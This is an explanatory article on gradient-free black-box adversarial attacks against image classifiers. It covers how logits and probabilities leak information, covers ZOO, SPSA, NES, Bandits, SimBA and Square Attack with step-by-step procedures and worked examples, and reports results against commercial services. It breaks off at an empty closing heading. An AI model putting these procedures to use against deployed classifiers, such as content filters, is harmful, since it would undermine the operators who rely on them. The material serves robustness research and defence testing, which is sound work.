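# Gradient-free black-box adversarial examples and the model outputs they depend on

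## Adversarial examples, logits and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. A person sees little or no difference between the original picture and the altered one. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but returns "bus" after a small and specific change to the pixel values.

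An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate such a change from its internal workings. Without a copy, the attacker has to submit a picture, read the model's output, alter the picture, and keep the alteration if it helped. Researchers call this a black-box attack. Its success depends largely on how much information each output contains, so the numbers a classifier computes just before it names a class matter to both attackers and defenders.

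In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces adversarial examples back to 1988, and to work in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks. Most demonstrations since then have come from laboratories. NIST also cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, and none had run an optimisation of the kind described below.

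### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes a greyscale image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for each pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Inception-v3, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, is the target in many of these experiments. It takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

From this list the classifier computes one raw number for each class, the logit, here z_i for class i. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

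p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might compute logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 for a photograph. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6, which add up to 68.4, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.798, 0.178 and 0.024. The label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat", which also has the largest logit because the exponential function preserves order. Researchers use "score" or "confidence score" loosely for any such graded output, and some services return scores that are neither logits nor true probabilities.

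### The attack as an optimisation problem

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the attacker's task in a form that most later work has kept. Given an image x, find the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

where C is the label that the classifier returns, t is the label the attacker wants, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, so the condition on the label becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, with y the correct class. On a network with 1,000 classes the difference is considerable, because an untargeted attack can end in any of 999 labels and a targeted attack in only one.

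The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and the two most common norms are L2 and L∞. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank a pair of changes in opposite order. If an attacker shifts each of Inception-v3's 268,203 input numbers by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the change has an L∞ norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 2.0. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white scores 1 on both. The first change is therefore much smaller than the second under L∞ but twice as large under L2, although nobody could see it. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception-v3, in one extreme case, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive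 as similar.

Many papers instead fix a perturbation budget in advance. For example, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) counts any misclassified image whose change stays within the budget as a success, however much of the budget it uses.

The condition on the label is awkward to work with. A label stays the same over a wide range of images and then jumps, so it gives no hint of whether a small change has brought the attack any closer. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a quantity that varies smoothly. In its untargeted form this is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit:

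m(x) = z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i

For the cat photograph, the margin is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) applies the same test to the output scores. Carlini and Wagner's own version is targeted, and its loss is max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, with negative values set to zero. The loss is therefore zero when no class has a larger logit than the target t. They minimise the size of the change plus a constant c times this loss, and look for the smallest c at which the attack still works.

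An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient of that sum, which shows how fast the sum rises or falls as each pixel value changes. The attacker then changes all the pixel values slightly, in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats the process from the new image. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps in their comparison of loss functions.

That comparison covered seven candidate losses and shows why logits in particular became so valuable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with target classes chosen at random, the attack using the logit-based loss found an adversarial example for every image. With probabilities in place of logits, the same formula succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range. The shape of the softmax probably explains the difference. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly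 along the straight path from the original image to the adversarial one. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start, which leaves the attack little slope to follow when it most matters.

### Why probabilities will do

It might seem to follow that a service which returns probabilities and keeps its logits private has given the attacker only the weaker signal. It has not, because a logarithm undoes the damage. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

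log p_i = z_i − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class is subtracted from another:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

In the example, log 0.798 − log 0.178 is 1.5, the same margin as before. The only thing about the logits that can't be recovered from the probabilities is a constant added to all of them. For instance, logits of 5.0, 3.5 and 1.5 would produce the same three probabilities. The constant doesn't affect the margin because it cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

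Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built their attack in *ZOO* on this substitution. They point out that Carlini and Wagner's method needs access to the inside of the model to read the logits and to compute the gradient. Using log-probabilities removes the first need, and estimating the gradient from repeated queries can remove the second. They call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network very often puts nearly all the probability on one class. For example, suppose two classes have logits of 20 and 2. If the attacker raises the second logit to 3, that class's probability rises from about 0.000000015 to 0.000000041, but the difference between the two probabilities is still 1.000000 to six decimal places. The difference between their logarithms falls from 18 to 17, which clearly shows progress. This requires exact probabilities, because the attacker can't see the change if the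 service rounds the second probability to 0.00.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much of this chain from pixels to label they can access. The table lists the levels of access from most to least and shows what an attacker at each level would receive for the photograph of the cat.

| Level of access | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Full model | Architecture and weights, and so every logit and gradient |
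| All scores | cat 0.798, dog 0.178, fox 0.024 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 1) | cat 0.798 |
| Label only | cat |
| No visible output | Nothing |

Most of the middle rows of this table have matched real services, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) give an example for each level in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Clarifai's detector of unsafe images returned a probability, which is equivalent to returning all the scores when there are only two classes. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and those scores did not sum to one. Google Photos returned labels without scores. For the bottom row, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, suggest a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detection system and cannot query it beforehand.

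How much a truncated list of scores hinders an attacker depends on the goal. An untargeted attack needs only the top two probabilities, because the margin involves only the correct class and its nearest rival. If the model returns only the top probability, the attacker in the example knows that dog and fox share the remaining 0.202, so the margin is between 1.4 and 2.1. A truncated list hinders a targeted attack more, because the target class will usually not be on the list when the attack begins.

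In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.05 on a single network, Inception-v3, and measured how the results changed as the attacker received less of the model's output. With all the probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million. Clarifai at the time charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a typical attack would cost less than $30 with all the scores and about $6,500 with the label alone. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, so the size of this gap is out of date, but Javeri and colleagues still describe attacks that use scores as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often.

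Suya and colleagues adapted attacks designed for the full set of scores to the top-k setting. The adapted attacks beat every earlier top-k attack but were still weaker than the best attacks that use only the label. Receiving scores cannot put an attacker at a disadvantage, since the attacker can ignore them. The shortfall reflects how little work had gone into the top-k setting, so the strength of published attacks is not a reliable measure of how much each level of access helps an attacker.

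### What counts as a black box

Everyone calls an attack white-box if the attacker has the full model, as in the top row of the table, but researchers use "black-box" differently for the rows below. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the term for a model that returns only labels. They chose this setting because they considered it more realistic, though they acknowledged that labels carry less information than probabilities, and they worked around the missing scores by training a substitute model to imitate the target. A year later, Chen and colleagues used the term for a model that returns a confidence score for every class. They noted that the definition "may vary" and called the bottom row of the table the "no-box" setting. Ilyas and colleagues took access to all the probabilities as the standard meaning and treated anything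 less as an additional restriction.

Black-box attacks can still differ greatly in how much information they get from the model. NIST classes attacks that use logits or confidence scores and attacks that use only labels together as black-box evasion. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), the black box returns only the top label. In *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026), it answers up to 10,000 queries and returns logits that the defence has multiplied by a factor unknown to the attacker. A success rate therefore means little until the reader knows which row of the table it belongs to.

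Brendel and colleagues objected early on that confidence scores and logits are rarely accessible in real applications, and preferred to name attacks after the information they use. Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2023) go further in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an attacker who can read the logits has already broken the traditional black-box assumption, and that a developer can block every score-based attack by returning only the predicted class. This defense works only if the attacker has no other way to learn the scores. The classifier still has to compute its logits before it can name a class, and when it runs on a chip within the attacker's reach, the attacker can measure the physical effects of that computation. Coqueret and colleagues used one such side channel, the chip's electromagnetic emissions, to recover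 the withheld logits. This kind of attacker does not need to know the weights, but does need physical access to the device, which an ordinary user of a remote service does not have.

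## Estimating the gradient from output scores

An attacker who has a model's scores but not its weights can only approximate the gradient of the margin. The attacker submits two images that differ very slightly and compares their margins to work out which way to change the picture. Optimisation researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Fu and colleagues describe score-based attacks in general as zeroth-order minimisation of the margin.

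### Two queries for every pixel value

Let f(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to lower, for example the margin. The slope of f with respect to pixel value number i is approximately

[f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i)] / 2h

Here h is a small step, and e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, so x + h e_i is the image x with one pixel value raised by h. This estimate is called the symmetric difference. A one-sided version needs about half as many queries because it compares each altered image with the original, which the attacker queries only once. Its error shrinks in proportion to h, while the symmetric version's shrinks in proportion to h², because the curvature of f affects both of its queries equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

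For example, suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has classes A and B and computes the logits z_A = 2x₁ + x₂ and z_B = x₁ + 3x₂. At x = (0.6, 0.2), these are 1.4 and 1.2, so the classifier returns A with a margin of 0.2. The attacker doesn't know the coefficients and makes four queries with h = 0.05.

| Image submitted | z_A | z_B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.20) | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
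| (0.55, 0.20) | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| (0.60, 0.25) | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.10 |
| (0.60, 0.15) | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

The first two rows give a slope of (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.1 = 1 for the first pixel. The last two give (0.10 − 0.30) / 0.1 = −2 for the second. The estimated gradient is (1, −2), which is exact because the margin is x₁ − 2x₂. To lower the margin, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its slope, to (0.5, 0.3). The logits there are 1.3 and 1.4, so the margin is −0.1 and the classifier returns B.

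The attacker used only the signs of the slopes because, under an L∞ budget, moving every pixel value by the full amount allowed lowers a linear function the most. Under an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. Because a real network is not linear, the attacker uses projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, re-estimates the gradient after each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

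Estimating one gradient this way takes 1,568 queries for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image and 536,406 for a 299-by-299-pixel colour image. At Clarifai's 2018 price, one gradient for the larger image would have cost about $1,300, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

An attacker can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested this on 1,000 photographs by keeping the correct sign of the gradient for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values and giving the others random signs. About half of the random signs would have been correct by chance, so roughly 60% of all the signs were right. A single step of 0.05 along these signs still changed the classification of more than 60% of the images. The methods below save queries by accepting errors of this kind.

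### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

Chen and colleagues were the first to drive a gradient-based attack on a neural network with finite differences. ZOO, the name of their attack, stands for zeroth-order optimisation. It needs the probability of every class. For an untargeted attack, the loss is

f(x) = max{ log p_y − max_{i≠y} log p_i, 0 }

This loss is the margin with negative values set to zero, so that it stops affecting the attack once the label has changed. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker multiplies the loss by a constant c and adds the squared L2 norm of the change to the input. Computing this second term requires no queries, since the attacker already knows the change.

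ZOO does not measure the whole gradient before moving. In each iteration it picks 128 pixel values, or coordinates, measures their slopes by symmetric differences with h = 0.0001, and updates only those. An iteration therefore takes 256 queries. The update follows Adam, a standard rule for training neural networks that sets the size of each step from running averages of past slopes. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. One extra query at the unaltered image supplies the curvature of every coordinate in the batch:

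[f(x + h e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h e_i)] / h²

Adam was usually faster and needed smaller changes to the image.

ZOO measures each slope almost exactly, but only for the coordinates in the current batch. On Inception-v3, visiting every coordinate once would take 2,096 iterations. Chen and colleagues therefore added three techniques for large images. The first searches for a colour noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the photograph before adding it, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. Noise this coarse may be unable to produce an adversarial example, so the second technique increases the pattern to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 as progress slows. The third chooses coordinates more often from the regions that the attack has already changed most, on the assumption that those regions affect the classification.

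In the 2017 tests, every untargeted attack succeeded on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Targeted attacks succeeded in 98.9% of cases on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, while the best attack through a substitute model succeeded in 26.7% and 11.5%. On MNIST the changes were almost as small as those found with full access to the network. But a run on MNIST could take 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, and the attacker might need up to nine runs to find a good value of c.

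Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 iterations per image on Inception-v3, or 384,000 queries. ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 photographs, with changes about three times as large in L2 norm as those of the white-box attack. They showed a single difficult case of a targeted attack, making the network classify a bagel as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, but 20,000 iterations were not enough when they searched at the full size from the start. One image is little evidence of how often such an attack would work, but it does show how much ZOO depended on reducing the number of unknowns.

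### Random directions: SPSA and NES

A pair of queries can also test a change to every pixel value at once. If v is any direction, then [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h approximates the slope of f along v. Multiplying that single number by v gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over m random directions improves it:

ĝ = (1/m) Σ_k { [f(x + h v_k) − f(x − h v_k)] / 2h } v_k

In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992, each entry of v_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attack again uses whatever scores are needed to compute f, and each step takes 2m queries regardless of image size.

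In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of −1 and gives the estimate (−1, −1), while (1, −1) has a slope of 3 and gives (3, −3). Neither estimate is correct alone, but their average is the true gradient, (1, −2). An attacker who drew only the first direction would step to (0.7, 0.3), where the margin falls to 0.1 but stays positive. Drawing only the second would lead to (0.5, 0.3), and the attack would succeed after two queries instead of four.

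A step against the first estimate lowers the margin even though the estimate has the wrong sign for one of the two pixels. To a first approximation, a small step against an estimate from a single direction never raises f. The estimate is also right on average, but it varies widely because the slopes of all the other pixel values add error to the estimate for each one. For an image with n pixel values and an estimate from m directions, the expected squared error is (n − 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(m / (m + n)), where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. On Inception-v3, this is 0.17 for 8,192 directions and 0.01 for 25.

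In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to test defences. They minimised the margin computed from the logits, with 8,192 directions per step, which takes 16,384 queries in the algorithm as written. They cared more about having an attack that seldom failed than about using few queries.

Several defences of the time had appeared strong because they made the gradient useless or impossible to compute. One compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and another, PixelDefend, first altered the image to look more like the training data. With SPSA, Uesato and colleagues could attack the whole system using only its outputs. Accuracy under attack fell from 15% to 0% for the JPEG defence and from 75% to 10% for PixelDefend. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against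 an attack that used the true gradient, so its robustness did not come from hiding the gradient.

They also compared three estimators on ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The network classified 75% of the photographs correctly before the attack. The table shows its accuracy after the attack for different numbers of finite-difference estimates per step.

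| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Random directions did far better than single coordinates in this comparison, but ZOO, the single-coordinate method, was at a disadvantage because it ran without its techniques for large images. SPSA and NES performed almost identically, and Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of estimator was relatively unimportant.

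NES, short for natural evolution strategies, reaches nearly the same formula from a different starting point. Imagine a cloud of images scattered around x by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and consider the average of f over the cloud. The gradient of this average is

∇ E[f(x + σu)] = (1/σ) E[f(x + σu) u]

where u is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so queries alone can estimate it. The result is the gradient of a slightly blurred version of f, and the blur disappears as σ shrinks.

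The estimate would be extremely noisy if each direction u were queried only once, because each term contains f(x)u/σ, which does not depend on the gradient and equals 1000f(x)u when σ = 0.001. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used each direction twice, once as u and once as −u. The unwanted terms cancel, leaving the SPSA formula with σ in place of h and Gaussian entries in place of ±1.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" describes an attack on Inception-v3 that used the target class's probability to estimate a gradient, then changed the image to raise that probability. Each step used 50 queries, two for each of 25 directions, and moved every pixel value by up to 0.01 according to the sign of the estimate. A targeted attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. The paper claims to use two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation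 attacks, but it includes no direct comparison with ZOO, which minimises an L2 norm instead of working within an L∞ budget.

The attack works even though each estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. This is probably because the errors in successive steps are independent and largely cancel, while the small component along the gradient points the same way each time and adds up.

### Bandits: keeping what earlier queries revealed

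NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether any estimator could do better with the same number of queries. They proved that when there are far fewer queries than pixel values, NES is almost equivalent to least squares, the best estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Attackers do have some prior knowledge, though, and the paper identifies two regularities they can exploit.

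The gradient changes slowly during an attack. In an NES attack on ImageNet photographs, the true gradients at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The gradient, like the picture itself, is also similar at neighbouring pixels. When Ilyas and colleagues replaced each square tile of the gradient with its average, the result still pointed in much the same direction. An attacker can therefore estimate one number for each tile, which leaves 36 times fewer unknowns when the tiles are 6 by 6 pixels.

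To use this prior knowledge, they borrowed a method from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option chosen. The attacker keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step, the attacker draws a Gaussian direction u, makes two queries, and corrects the estimate:

v ← v + r { [f(x + h(v + au)) − f(x + h(v − au))] / ah } u

Here r sets the size of the correction, h the size of the change to the image, and a how far the two trial directions lie from v. If f rises faster along v + au than along v − au, v moves towards u. Under an L∞ budget, a slightly different correction keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The attacker then moves the image against v and carries v over to the next step. If the attack uses tiles, v and u hold one number per tile, and the attacker enlarges both to the size of the image before adding them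 to it.

The method uses the same scores as before and takes only two queries per step. A single correction is as noisy as any estimate from one direction, but v averages over many corrections. The priors also introduce errors, because v lags behind when the gradient changes direction and cannot represent detail finer than a tile.

Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Under an L∞ budget, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack with both priors failed on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on average and the bandit attack needed 703. Under an L2 budget, the failure rates were 34.4% and 15.5%. When the bandit attack carried its estimate over from step to step but didn't use tiles, it failed on 11.6% of images under the L∞ budget, so both priors contributed.

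But on VGG16, an older network, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images under the L2 budget, compared with 11.6% for NES. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings on Inception-v3 and reused them unchanged.

### Which methods remain in use

Bandits is still a standard baseline, but it is no longer the strongest attack. Javeri and colleagues ran it in October 2026 against ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. Without any defence, it succeeded on 87.1% of images with an average of 252 queries. Square Attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that help, succeeded on 99.5% with an average of 134 queries.

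*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also tests NES and Bandits, but the ranking is reversed. The attack changes the internal representation from which an image generator rebuilds the picture, rather than changing the pixels directly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted six score-based attacks to this setting and allowed each at most 720 queries per image. Averaged over eleven classifiers, accuracy fell to 12.6% with NES and 16.7% with Bandits, but only to 24.1% with Square Attack. The best result, 12.1%, came from ZOsignSGD, which uses one-sided differences along Gaussian directions and keeps only the signs. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to these estimators changing every coordinate in every query, while Square Attack makes local changes. They set no limit on the change to the pixels, so their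 figures aren't comparable with those of attacks under an L∞ budget.

ZOO now appears mostly in accounts of earlier work. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) both describe it as a gradient-estimation attack, but neither of the two comparisons above includes ZOO or SPSA. One successor, *AutoZOOM*, replaced ZOO's coordinates with random directions and added an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Attackers have also used ZOO with logits they extract from a chip, where the main drawback is again the number of queries.

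Researchers have used SPSA mainly to test defences. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, several training methods that looked robust against gradient-based attacks did poorly against SPSA, a sign that they had only obscured the gradient.

### When the difference disappears

All these estimators divide a small difference between scores by a small step. If the difference is smaller than the scores' precision, the estimate is zero or pure noise, however many queries the attacker makes.

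One cause of near-zero gradient estimates is a saturated softmax, which puts nearly all the probability on a single class. The derivative of a probability p_i with respect to its own logit is p_i(1 − p_i), and with respect to another logit j it is −p_i p_j. Both approach zero as one probability approaches 1. Many attacks use the difference between the two largest probabilities as their loss, according to Javeri and colleagues, and this loss becomes flat in the same way.

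In the earlier example, the two classes have logits of 20 and 2. If one pixel value changes the margin with a slope of 1 and h = 0.0001, the margins in the two queries differ by 0.0002, but the difference between the probabilities changes by only 6 × 10⁻¹². In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both queries give the same loss and the estimated slope is zero. The logarithm in ZOO's loss avoids this until the margin exceeds roughly 103. The second probability then falls below about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive value a 32-bit number can hold, so it becomes 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

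The other cause is a step that is too small. Every value of f contains a rounding error. If that error is at most r, it can change the symmetric difference by up to r/h, which grows as h shrinks. The curvature of f adds an error of about Mh²/6, where M is the size of the third derivative of f, and this error shrinks with h. The sum of the two is smallest at h = (3r/M)^(1/3), so the best step depends on the precision of the scores. An attacker usually knows neither r nor M, and *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, treats the step as a setting to tune by experiment.

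Rounding the two-pixel classifier's logits to two decimals shows the effect. With h = 0.05, the attacker still recovers (1, −2). With h = 0.004, the estimate is (2.5, −2.5), which has the right signs but the wrong sizes. With h = 0.001, all four queries return logits of 1.40 and 1.20, so the estimate is (0, 0).

Rounding can also affect the input. ZOO's step of 0.0001 is far smaller than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, so it is lost when the attacker saves the image. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.001, as in the NES attack, would leave about 95% of the pixel values unchanged after rounding. Such small steps work only when the attacker can submit unrounded pixel values directly, as researchers do with a model on their own computer.

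Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's method keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as (1 + tanh w)/2 and searching over w. This function is nearly flat where the pixel value is close to 0 or 1, and most pixels in a handwritten digit are black or white, so a step of 0.0001 in w barely changed the image and the estimated gradients vanished. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues dropped the substitution and moved pixel values back into range after each update.

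Larger steps avoid these losses of precision but measure the slope less accurately. An attacker can also stop estimating slopes, make changes to the input large enough to change the scores, and keep the ones that lower the margin.

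## Searching at random with the score as a guide

Since 1963, optimisation researchers have used random search, which tries random changes and keeps only those that improve the score. Unlike a gradient estimate, it depends only on which of two scores is lower, not on how far apart they are. If the score is a single probability, replacing it with its logarithm would therefore not affect which changes the attacker keeps. The proposed changes can also be large, so rounding the scores often doesn't affect which is lower, even when it would reduce a finite difference to zero.

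### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the idea to fewer than 20 lines of code. Their attack, SimBA, needs a step size ε and a set of directions that each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. It then works as follows:

1. Query the original image and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Draw an unused direction q at random.
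3. Query the current image with εq added. If the probability has fallen, keep the change and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, query the current image with εq subtracted, and keep that change if the probability has fallen.
5. If neither change helps, discard q and return to step 2. Stop when the label changes or the queries run out.

For example, the two-pixel classifier from the previous section has margin x₁ − 2x₂. The attacker starts at (0.6, 0.2) with ε = 0.08 and uses the two pixels as directions.

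| Image submitted | Probability of A | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20) | 0.550 | Starting point |
| (0.68, 0.20) | 0.570 | Reject |
| (0.52, 0.20) | 0.530 | Keep |
| (0.52, 0.28) | 0.490 | Keep; the label is now B |

The directions are at right angles to one another, so no step cancels or reinforces another. After T accepted steps, the L2 norm of the change is at most ε√T, here 0.113. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps for the same norm.

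The method works because a direction only has to lower the probability when the attacker moves one way along it, and for a nearly linear function one of the two ways almost always does. Guo and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50. When each direction was a single colour value of one pixel, either adding or subtracting lowered the probability for 73% of the directions. The figure rose to 98% when each direction was a low-frequency cosine wave spread across the whole picture. These waves come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of such waves. Trying a direction took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

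In the main test, on 1,000 photographs with ε = 0.2, SimBA fooled ResNet-50 on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. The average L2 norm was 3.98, equivalent to about 400 full steps. The DCT version, which restricts the search to low frequencies, succeeded on 97.8% with 1,283 queries and a norm of 3.06, while the bandits attack succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251 queries. In targeted attacks, the DCT version needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for single pixels, but it succeeded on 96.5% of images instead of 100%.

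Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, even though it returned only a truncated list of scores. They minimised the largest score among the three concepts that originally ranked highest, and counted the attack as a success when all three had left the top of the list. The attack succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries per image, which cost $7.50 at Google's price at the time. The service labelled one altered photograph of camera equipment as a gun.

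SimBA's main weakness is that it never revisits a direction, so an early step that later proves unhelpful stays in the image and uses up part of the perturbation budget. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that, under a fixed L2 budget of 5, the DCT version of SimBA failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50 and 35.5% on Inception-v3.

### Square Attack: patches at the edge of the budget

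Square Attack avoids this problem by letting new changes overwrite old ones. It uses the margin as its score. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random. Query the result and record the margin.
2. Place a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set every value in the square to ε above or below its value in the original image.
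3. Query the new image. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore what was there before.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on, and stop when the margin falls below zero.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or 67 by 67 pixels on Inception-v3. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. The last squares are 4 by 4 pixels. Large squares make coarse progress early, and small ones refine the pattern later.

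From the first query, Square Attack changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed, except where that would push the value outside the valid range. SimBA instead moves away from the original image one small step at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose to start at the limits of the allowed change because successful L∞ attacks usually end there, as they would for a linear function.

Square perturbations suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the picture. A filter's output can change most when the attacker alters every pixel in its window, and a square contains more whole windows than any other shape of the same area. For a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 windows, a 3-by-12 rectangle contains 10, and 36 scattered pixels may contain none. Using one sign for the whole square helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.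 If the gradient is constant over an h-by-h square, a single sign changes the score in proportion to h², while signs chosen independently for each pixel mostly cancel and change it in proportion to h.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Every variant below fooled the network on practically all of the 1,000 images, but the number of queries differed greatly.

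| Shape of each change | Signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 93 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 73 |

Replacing the stripes with random noise raised the average number of queries for squares from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. On Inception-v3, the full attack failed on 0.3% of images and needed 197 queries on average, compared with 3.4% and 957 for the bandits attack. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network at least half the time.

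For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the log-probability of the target class. They suspected that, with the margin, the highest-scoring other class kept switching, so successive changes to the image worked against each other. With the new score, the attack made the network predict the target class for every image, using a median of 2,859 queries. This was about a quarter of what NES needed on the same network with the same budget.

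Random search also works where gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, 100 restarts of a white-box gradient attack with an L2 budget of 2.5 left accuracy at 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack left it at 2.4%. Researchers therefore use Square Attack to check defences, as they do with SPSA.

An attack that needs few queries can still make changes that people notice. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), more than half of the survey participants rated the changes made by pixel-based SimBA and Square Attack as "very much visible". Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation budget of 0.05 produces visible changes. With a smaller budget of 4/255, which they describe as imperceptible, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652.

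### Populations, grids and learned proposals

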